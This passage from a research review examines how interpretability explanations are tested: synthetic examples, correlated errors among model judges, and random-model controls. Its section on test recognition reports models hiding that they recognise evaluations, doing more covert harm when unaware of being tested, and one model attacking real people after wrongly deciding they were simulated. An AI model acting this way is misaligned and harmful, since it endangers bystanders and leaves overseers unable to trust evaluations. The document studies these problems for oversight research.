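An AUC of 0.83 gives a clarity of 0.67, and an AUC of 0.5 gives 0. The formula ignores the sign, so a feature that is reliably less active on the concept also gets a high score.

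Responsiveness applies the same formula to the ordinary passages that the evaluating model has rated from 0 to 2, leaving out those rated 1.

Purity is the average precision on those same rated passages. The researchers rank the passages by activation. At each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of passages so far that express it, and then they average those shares. For example, if two of four passages express the concept and they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so purity is 0.83. If a feature is also strongly active on unrelated passages, those passages rank near the top and lower the score.

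The combination of low and high scores helps to show what is wrong with a description. Puri and colleagues give four examples:

| What is wrong | Scores that suffer |
|---|---|
| The feature responds to "under someone's belt", but the description is only "belt" | Clarity |
| The feature responds to "each" and to many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The description gives the main concept, but the feature also responds to others | Purity |
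| The description is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

The description "belt" is also too broad, but it scored high on responsiveness and purity, probably because the ordinary passages contained few belts of the kind people wear. The evaluating model would have rated the passages with "under her belt" as being about belts, the feature was active on them, and nothing in the sample contradicted the description. This example is some of the best evidence that testing with generated text can reveal mistakes that are missed with ordinary text.

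A low clarity score can also result from how the model writes the passages. Puri and colleagues compared the published descriptions for two sparse autoencoders, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. Average clarity fell from 0.43 for the smaller to 0.29 for the larger, while responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. They suggest that the larger autoencoder splits concepts more finely, which makes its features harder to describe. But a model that always writes the most common version of a concept would produce the same pattern, since a more specialised feature is less likely to respond to that version. Having people write passages from a few dozen of the same descriptions would help separate the two causes.

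Puri and colleagues also warn about bias in the models that write and rate the passages. A model may mention the language when it describes a feature that responds to a concept only in German, for example, but leave it out when the feature responds only in English. If the model that writes the passages then uses only English, the test cannot reveal the omission.

### How generated pictures differ from photos

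Astolfi and colleagues' study of concept vectors is the most thorough comparison of generated and real examples. They used 3,860 real images of 41 concepts: 13 textures and 10 materials from standard photo collections, 10 object categories from ImageNet, and 8 concepts whose photos they gathered through search engines. Three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1) each drew 200 images per concept, using one fixed prompt for objects and another for textures.

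The researchers computed concept vectors in four image classifiers. The vector for "striped" is the average activation on striped images minus the average on unrelated images. They computed it once from the real photos and once from each generator's pictures, and compared the results. They also measured how alike the images themselves were using CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers. These are the averages:

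| | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of concept vector to the real one | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.588 | |
| Similarity of images to real ones (CLIP) | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.708 | |
| Similarity of images within a set (CLIP) | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.876 | 0.743 |
| Fall in importance after removing the concept | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

Astolfi and colleagues conclude from the first row that generated and real vectors agree only partly. Similarity also varied widely between concepts, from between 0.70 and 0.82 for "guitarist" to between 0.16 and 0.31 for "cast iron". The real photos of cast iron came from search engines, so the low similarity could be due to the photos as much as to the generators.

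It is hard to say how bad a similarity of 0.54 is. Ramaswamy and colleagues found an average similarity below 0.1 between vectors from two collections of *real* photos, though they computed the vectors differently. Here, the researchers subtracted the same unrelated images from both sets, which tends to make the vectors more alike. The most useful comparison would be with a second, independently gathered set of real photos of each concept.

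The CLIP results suggest that the main problem is a lack of variety. Two real photos of a concept have an average similarity of 0.743, only a little more than a real photo and a generated one. Generated pictures of a concept are much more like each other, especially those from GPT-Image-1, which Astolfi and colleagues say often repeats a style. Concept vectors from two separate samples of generated pictures also agreed more than those from two samples of real photos, at every sample size. An analyst who checks a concept vector with more pictures from the same generator will therefore see high agreement partly because the pictures vary so little.

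The researchers then tested whether generated pictures would change an explanation. For each concept they chose a related class, such as zebras for "striped", and calculated how much the concept contributed to the classifier's score for that class. Using generated pictures instead of real ones changed this contribution by about 0.04 on average, up or down.

Finally, they had GPT-Image-1 edit the class photos to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. If a concept vector represents the concept, its importance should drop after the edit. It fell by 0.031 on average for vectors from real photos, but by only about half that for vectors from generated pictures, so the generated vectors may partly reflect something that the edit left in place. Switching from real to generated pictures, which gave the earlier figure of 0.04, changed the importance at least as much as deleting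 the concept did. This comparison is rough, because the 0.04 ignores the direction of the changes, while rises and falls cancel out in the 0.031.

The removal test depends on how well GPT-Image-1 edited the photos. The importance of a concept, measured using real photos, tended to fall more when the classifier's confidence in the class fell more (rank correlation 0.656). Astolfi and colleagues take this as a sign that the removal worked, but a clumsy edit that spoils the photo could lower both. One edit removed the roundness from a golf ball, which must change much else in the picture. GPT-Image-1 also drew one of the three sets of concept images, which could have favoured that set. There is no sign that it did, since the drop was smallest for that set's vectors.

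### The case for generating examples anyway

The strongest practical reason to use generated images is that some concepts are rare. By the formula that Yan and colleagues used, 10,000 images give a margin of error of about 0.73 if one in a thousand shows the concept. With a generator, the researcher can make half of the images show it, which reduces the margin to about 0.05. However, the smaller margin applies only to the neuron's behaviour on that generator's pictures.

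Generated examples are also cheap. Astolfi and colleagues paid about $150 for all the GPT-Image-1 pictures, including the edited photos. Researchers can ask a model for exact contrasts that a collection is unlikely to contain, such as the same refusal with and without an apology.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that an explanation based on a fixed set of photos may reflect gaps in that set, so a separate experiment should test the explanation. They collect the 20 photos that activate a neuron most, crop each to the region that activates it, and group similar crops. For each group, CLIP picks the best-fitting phrases from a list. An image generator then draws each phrase, and the researchers measure the activation rate, the share of generated pictures that strongly activate the neuron.

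The photos that activated one neuron suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and more photos from the same source might not have shown which was right. The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the researchers rejected the beard explanation.

Ji and colleagues describe the generated pictures as independent of the original photos, but concede that the generator's training data may still influence them. The photos and the pictures could therefore have the same patterns.

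Ji and colleagues' headline result is that in one classifier, ResNet-50, their explanations had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But their method uses the activation rate to filter out bad explanations, so it has an advantage when the activation rate is also the measure of success. On the classifier's output neurons, where the class names provide an outside standard, the two methods scored almost the same. Similarity to the right name was 0.791 for Ji and colleagues' method and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect when both chose from the same list of common words. These were different neurons, and perhaps easier to explain, so the real improvement could be larger than this comparison suggests.

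Developers increasingly rely on generated data for similar reasons. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts in responsible AI for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. The developers valued generated data because real data was scarce or expensive, but they mostly checked it by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it. These checks would catch a picture of the wrong animal but are much less likely to catch a lack of variety. Someone who reads twenty good refusals one at a time may not notice that all twenty apologise.

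### When a test detects machine text instead

A test that compares generated examples with ordinary ones can end up measuring the difference between machine and human writing. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) showed this in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* for membership tests, which try to tell whether a passage was in a model's training data. Newly generated text seems ideal for evaluating these tests because researchers need passages that were definitely not in the training data.

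Naseh and Mireshghallah used GPT-Neo 2.7B, a language model with public training data, and Wikipedia passages known to be inside or outside that data. They then replaced the passages from outside the data with machine-written ones, which they made by giving a language model the first 30 tokens of each original and letting it continue for up to 200 tokens. Here, the AUC is the chance that a passage from the training data gets a higher membership score than one from outside it.

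The table shows two of the five tests. The first scores a passage by how well GPT-Neo predicts it. The second also adjusts for how much zlib, a standard compression program, can shrink the passage.

| Who wrote the passages from outside the training data | AUC, prediction only | AUC, adjusted for compression |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.238 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.799 |
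| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.650 |

With passages from Llama 3.1, the first test's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.20, so in about 80% of pairs the test rated text that GPT-Neo had never seen as more likely to be training data than text the model had trained on. Naseh and Mireshghallah argue that language models write text that is easy for language models to predict, and that the test treats predictable text as training data. Text from Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 had the same effect, so the text doesn't have to come from the model being tested. The effect was weaker on scientific papers, where the first test's AUC stayed above 0.5 with passages from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

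The results of the compression-adjusted test, which they regard as a more robust exception, look just as suspicious. Its AUC rose from 0.623 to 0.958 when Llama 2 wrote the outside passages, and changing their author cannot have made the test that much better at recognising training data. The test probably also responds to machine-written text, but in the opposite direction, which inflates its AUC.

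Clarity scores could have the same problem, because the passages that match the description are machine-written and the comparison passages mostly come from people. The feature that responds to chatbot prose but has the explanation "medical advice" might be active on these shares of passages:

| | Medical advice | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 90% | 90% |
| Human-written | 10% | 10% |

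If a feature responds to machine-written text but is explained as responding to medical advice, a flawed test can make the explanation look very good. For example, a test that compares machine-written medical advice with human text on other topics might find the feature active on 90% of the medical passages and 10% of the others. Comparing medical and non-medical passages by the same kind of author would show that the topic makes no difference.

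Generating the comparison passages too would fix this, but Puri and colleagues chose not to because they feared that a model told to write *without* mentioning a concept would produce unnatural text, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant struggle not to. Hoang and colleagues avoid that problem by asking for a different topic, such as breeds of dog. The researcher still needs some human-written medical advice, since a feature might respond to the topic only in machine-written text.

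Nobody appears to have measured how much machine style inflates clarity scores. Kopf and colleagues' results with random names suggest that this inflation is not a general problem for the output neurons of image classifiers. That may not hold for language models, because those neurons learned to recognise objects, and a language model may well have features that respond to style.

### When the model recognises the test

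Alignment audits depend heavily on artificial examples because natural examples of deception are scarce. Even when a chatbot tells a user something false, it is often unclear whether the model represented the statement as false or made a mistake. Auditors therefore construct situations in which a model has a reason to deceive someone, and may have another model write the emails and documents used in them.

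The subject model may detect that the situation is artificial. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not identify the cause of this response, which could be machine-written documents or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

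Staged scenarios create a more serious version of the machine-text problem for interpretability. Suppose a feature is active in every scenario where the model deceives someone and inactive in ordinary conversations. An explainer labels the feature "deception", and the label passes a test on a hundred newly generated scenarios. But the feature might represent "this is a test" instead. Every deception scenario in the sample was staged and every honest conversation was real, so both explanations make the same predictions. To tell them apart, the auditor needs equally artificial scenarios in which the model has no reason to deceive and behaves honestly. A deception feature should be inactive in these scenarios, while a feature for being tested should stay active.

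Recognising a test can also change what the model does. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. An audit with obviously artificial scenarios may therefore collect few examples of the behaviour being studied, and those may not be typical.

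cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. The 43% figure also depends on interpretability, because an investigator used interpretability tools to look for the awareness inside the model and a judge then scored the results. If the investigator misread the model's internal signals, the figure would be wrong too.

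An auditor can't conclude that a scenario seemed real to the model just because the transcript doesn't mention a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad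 behaviour as important evidence when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, an auditor who finds a feature for "this is a test" should not assume that the model is being tested whenever the feature is active.

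## When the explainer and the scorer make the same mistakes

An auditor who doubts an explanation can ask another company's model to score it. A good score adds a lot of evidence if the two models tend to make different mistakes, but little if they share a mistake, such as taking "text that declines a request" to mean an apology.

Language models usually both write and score explanations, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a self-referential loop in *DECODE*. Their software shows researchers explanations from three explainers and three kinds of score. They treat agreement among the explainers as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists compare how several people code the same interview. They concede that explainers may agree because they share a bias, and they use the scores as an independent check, but language models produce those scores too. People therefore also label a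 small set of features in the software, and a classifier extends their labels to the rest.

### What a second pass is worth

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose half of all explanations are right. A right explanation passes each check 90% of the time, and a wrong one passes 10% of the time. After k passes in a row, the probability that an explanation is right is

P = 0.9ᵏ / (0.9ᵏ + w)

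where w is the chance that a wrong explanation passes all k checks. If the checkers make independent mistakes, w is 0.1 for one check and 0.01 for two. One pass raises belief from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to 98.8%.

Suppose that half of the wrong explanations contain a mistake that every checker shares, so these explanations always pass. The other half pass each check 10% of the time. For one check, w is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and belief rises only to 62%. For two checks, w is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, and belief is still 62%.

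| Wrong explanations that every checker passes | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| One in ten | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Half | 62% | 62% | 59% |

Belief in the explanation eventually falls because correct explanations sometimes fail by chance, while explanations that contain the shared mistake never fail. A checker that does not share the mistake is far more useful. After an explanation has passed one of the related checkers, passing an independent one raises belief in it from 62% to 94%.

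### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Overall agreement would be less informative, because two accurate models agree on most questions by getting them right. The researchers used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM, and estimated how agreement on wrong answers varied with the models' developer, architecture and accuracy.

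| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not estimated |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

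On HELM, then, two very accurate models from different companies would typically share more errors than two average models from the same company. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. But the researchers also found strong correlations in a rating task, which is closer to what a scorer does. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models, the differences between each model's ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

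When one model's answers serve as the answer key, another model gets credit for every mistake the two share. In the HELM data, each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

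κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, for example, two models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

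Nine models then judged free-text answers from other models to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

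*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges overrated models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. But the Llama judges in Goel and colleagues' study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, so choosing a judge from another family may not remove the bias.

Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even between models from different developers. They worry that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to spot, while those mistakes also become more alike. Their results are correlations and do not establish why the errors converge.

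Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

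### Would a different kind of judge help?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, which Chen had used to score explanations, and Perplexity's Decider. Both are decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and, unlike chatbots, write no text. The paper compared them with three fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged essays, dialogue and other material against written criteria, with human ratings as the standard.

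Seven of the nine datasets used graded scales. From each of these, Rao and Callison-Burch took a decision model's 12 most confident errors and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong rating.

| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model verdicts that repeated the error | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 218 of 252 (86.5%) |
| Expected if the errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |

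The expected figures are based on how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. They are high because they allow for general tendencies such as harsh marking. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

Some of these may not be real errors. Where several people had rated each item, they disagreed on 62 of the 72 items in Jev's sample. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Shared training data is another possible cause. The Decider's training code labels synthetic examples with an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges, and Jev's training data is undisclosed. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these causes.

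An explanation is also a short written criterion that leaves a lot unspecified, so scorers with quite different designs could all apply "text that declines a request" too narrowly.

### What a contradiction check can find

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

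false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims pass both models. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

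The researchers tested 15 open models from five families. They had each model answer in text and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from the model's activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Using probes instead of text answers reduced false agreement, from 13.3% to 9.1% in one comparison, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers.

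Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without that knowledge by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, a model might judge "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if a second model also accepts both, the two share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on their rate of false agreement.

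The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim, so the check finds the error. In the other four, both models accept the false claim, "larger", and reject the true one, "smaller". Two models that had compared the numbers correctly would also accept one claim and reject the other, so nobody can tell the two cases apart without knowing the answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset.

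An auditor could apply the check to explanations by asking two models whether a curt "No" is a refusal and, separately, whether it is something other than a refusal. A model that answers yes to both is unreliable. But if both models classify a reply as a refusal only if it includes an apology, they will consistently label "No" as something else. A feature that responds to apologies will be inactive on "No", so the labels will match the activations, and the wrong explanation, that the feature responds to refusals, will pass.

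### When both models already know the answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, examines a case where the explainer and the judge had both learned the expected answer. The researchers built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits, which are groups of model components that together perform a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. Human experts had already published explanations of all six.

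| Task | Subject model | Components | Groups in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads and 4 other components | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
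| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent received the list of components and 20 example prompts. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and revised them, using about 14 tool calls on average. In one kind of experiment, it replaced a component's output with the output from a different prompt to see how the model's prediction changed. Claude then grouped components with similar roles. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the experts' descriptions, and the agent's score was the share of explanations that GPT-5 matched correctly.

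The agent seemed competitive with the experts, though it rarely matched them perfectly. But a simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an answer in one step, did about as well. Scoring only the final answer gave the agent no credit for designing good experiments and could reward an answer that wasn't based on experiments.

When the researchers asked Claude about the first circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5 also recalled the published findings. Both models had learned about the same research, so the judge was not independent of the explainer even though they came from different companies. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so the overlap would have been easy to miss. For the box task, Claude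 did not claim to know the published result, but it guessed a similar method without running an experiment.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results for the first circuit with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain Claude's success. With fewer shuffled results, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that Claude remembered the answer or that it recognised the real pattern despite the shuffling.

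The published explanations were not always a reliable standard either. Experts had described one head in Pythia as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In the box task, several heads that experts had described as fetching the right object did not consistently do so. An agent could lose marks for describing such heads more accurately than the experts did.

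The researchers propose a test that uses neither expert descriptions nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They first swap the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, then separately those that determine what information it passes on. The average change in the model's predictions is the distance between the two heads. To score a grouping, they calculate for each head

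s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. They then average s over all the heads. A positive score means that heads tend to be more interchangeable with members of their own group than with outsiders.

On the five tasks that Haklay and colleagues scored this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Groupings with higher scores tended to match the experts' more closely on four of the tasks, but there was almost no relationship on the fifth. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept. It can show that heads belong together, but not that the agent has correctly described what they do.

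### What related models still catch

A second model is still worth using, because many of the first model's mistakes are careless ones that the second does not share. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the less accurate of two probes exposed about 40% of the better one's errors by disagreeing with it. Failed checks are especially informative. In the illustrative example where half of the wrong explanations contain a shared mistake, a pass raises the belief that an explanation is correct from 50% to 62%, but a failure lowers it to 18%.

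*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a benchmark for circuit explanations, takes the lower of two judges' scores. This limits the damage when one judge is too generous, but it doesn't help when both overlook the same flaw. The benchmark also leaves out the judges' scores for how soundly an agent planned to validate its explanation, because those scores agreed only moderately with people's.

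Comparing a scorer with people gives better evidence that it is competent. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the scoring task for 30 features, and GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. *RouterInterp* (2026) found in a small study that its scorer agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a second model agreed with the original judge on 80.4% of pass-or-fail decisions for one score. Two people checked the same score on 40 features and agreed with 95.0% and 92.5% of the system's decisions.

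These studies make it less likely that scorers routinely misread explanations. But they can't rule out errors that come from the examples, because bad examples would mislead a person as well as a model.

Stronger models also seem to make better scorers. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly passages express a concept, then compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. The table shows how often each model's rating matched GPT-4o's.

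| Model | GPT-4o said absent | Partly expressed | Clearly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

Puri and colleagues conclude that larger, more capable models give better evaluations, but they measure quality by agreement with GPT-4o, which they chose as the reference because of its benchmark results. The conclusion is convincing for the smallest model, since GPT-4o probably wasn't the one at fault in most of their disagreements. The stronger models' high agreement with GPT-4o is harder to interpret. More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so stronger models could agree with GPT-4o more often even on the passages it gets wrong.

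Human ratings could settle this, but only if people also rate passages on which the strong models all agree, since reviewing only the disagreements would miss every shared mistake. A random sample of a few hundred passages would give a rough estimate of how often the models are wrong together. But to find out whether the models all recognize only some kinds of refusal, people would need to rate many kinds, including curt ones.

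## Tests whose answer the data supplier does not control

Another judge, human or model, can catch a misread explanation but cannot fix a bad set of examples. Some tests depend much less on either the judge or the examples. Researchers can run the whole procedure on something that should fail, plant a rule in a model and check whether the explanation matches it, or use an explanation to predict how the model will respond to a change and then make the change to test the prediction.

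### Controls that should fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found small regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed predictive by chance.

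*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to AI. It recommends running an interpretability method on the trained model and on B altered versions that lack the learned mechanism, then calculating

p = (1 + number of altered versions that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 100 random models match the trained model's score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Even 20 random models can give a p below 0.05 if none of them matches that score.

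One control randomises all the model's weights to test whether the result depends on training at all. Another randomises the layers but keeps the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input) to test whether the information was already in the embeddings. A third shuffles the labels to test whether the method would find a pattern in arbitrary categories.

In one experiment, probes trained on BERT's activations classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and only the later layers clearly did better than random layers. Comparing the probes only with guessing would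 have made it look as though the model had worked out information that was already in its input.

### Random models and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to the standard testing loop in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As another control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random numbers, so that no token had a consistent representation. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

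For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models did relatively worse. The marks that fuzzing adds to passages probably don't explain the overlap, because the control's passages had marks too.

The explanations of the random models could still be correct. Many of these models' features were active on a single word, such as "papers" or "small", and an explanation that names the word is correct. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can pick out that word. A high average score therefore shows that a model has describable features, but not that it learned them. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens.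 The spread increased towards the later layers in trained models but not in random ones.

Some explanations did describe a meaning that was not there. The strongest examples of one random-model feature came from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's directions stayed at theirs, so chance largely determined what activated each feature. In the third, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

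The table gives results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The second column shows how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. The third column shows how well the researchers could change one fact in the model's answers, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Identifying a concept | Changing one fact |
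|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explanations for the fully trained autoencoder were right on 90% of test passages, compared with 88% for the version that stayed near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders, so the usual scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

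The word "match" is too strong for most of their baselines. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7. The version with the close match was also much less random than it sounds. Its encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was trained without restriction, and explanation scores depend on when features are active. Its decoder could also learn. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, but training can raise this to about 0.6 while the direction keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The result does show that a severe restriction on the autoencoder barely changes its explanation score.

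Controls of this sort can reveal that almost any explanation, or any model, would get a similar score, but they are much worse at detecting that an explanation is only nearly right. Suppose a feature responds to apologies, its explanation is "refusals", and every refusal in the test contains an apology. If the researcher swaps in another feature's explanation, such as "names of cities", the score falls sharply because "refusals" fits the test passages better. "Refusals" therefore passes the control easily, even though it is wrong.

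*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that beating a random model is a weak test of an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. In its simplest example, a system's input is 0 or 1. Two parts of the system, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The explanations "only A matters" and "only B matters" both predict every output correctly. To tell them apart, a researcher has to interfere with the system. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, but "only B matters" predicts 0.

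### Rules planted in a model

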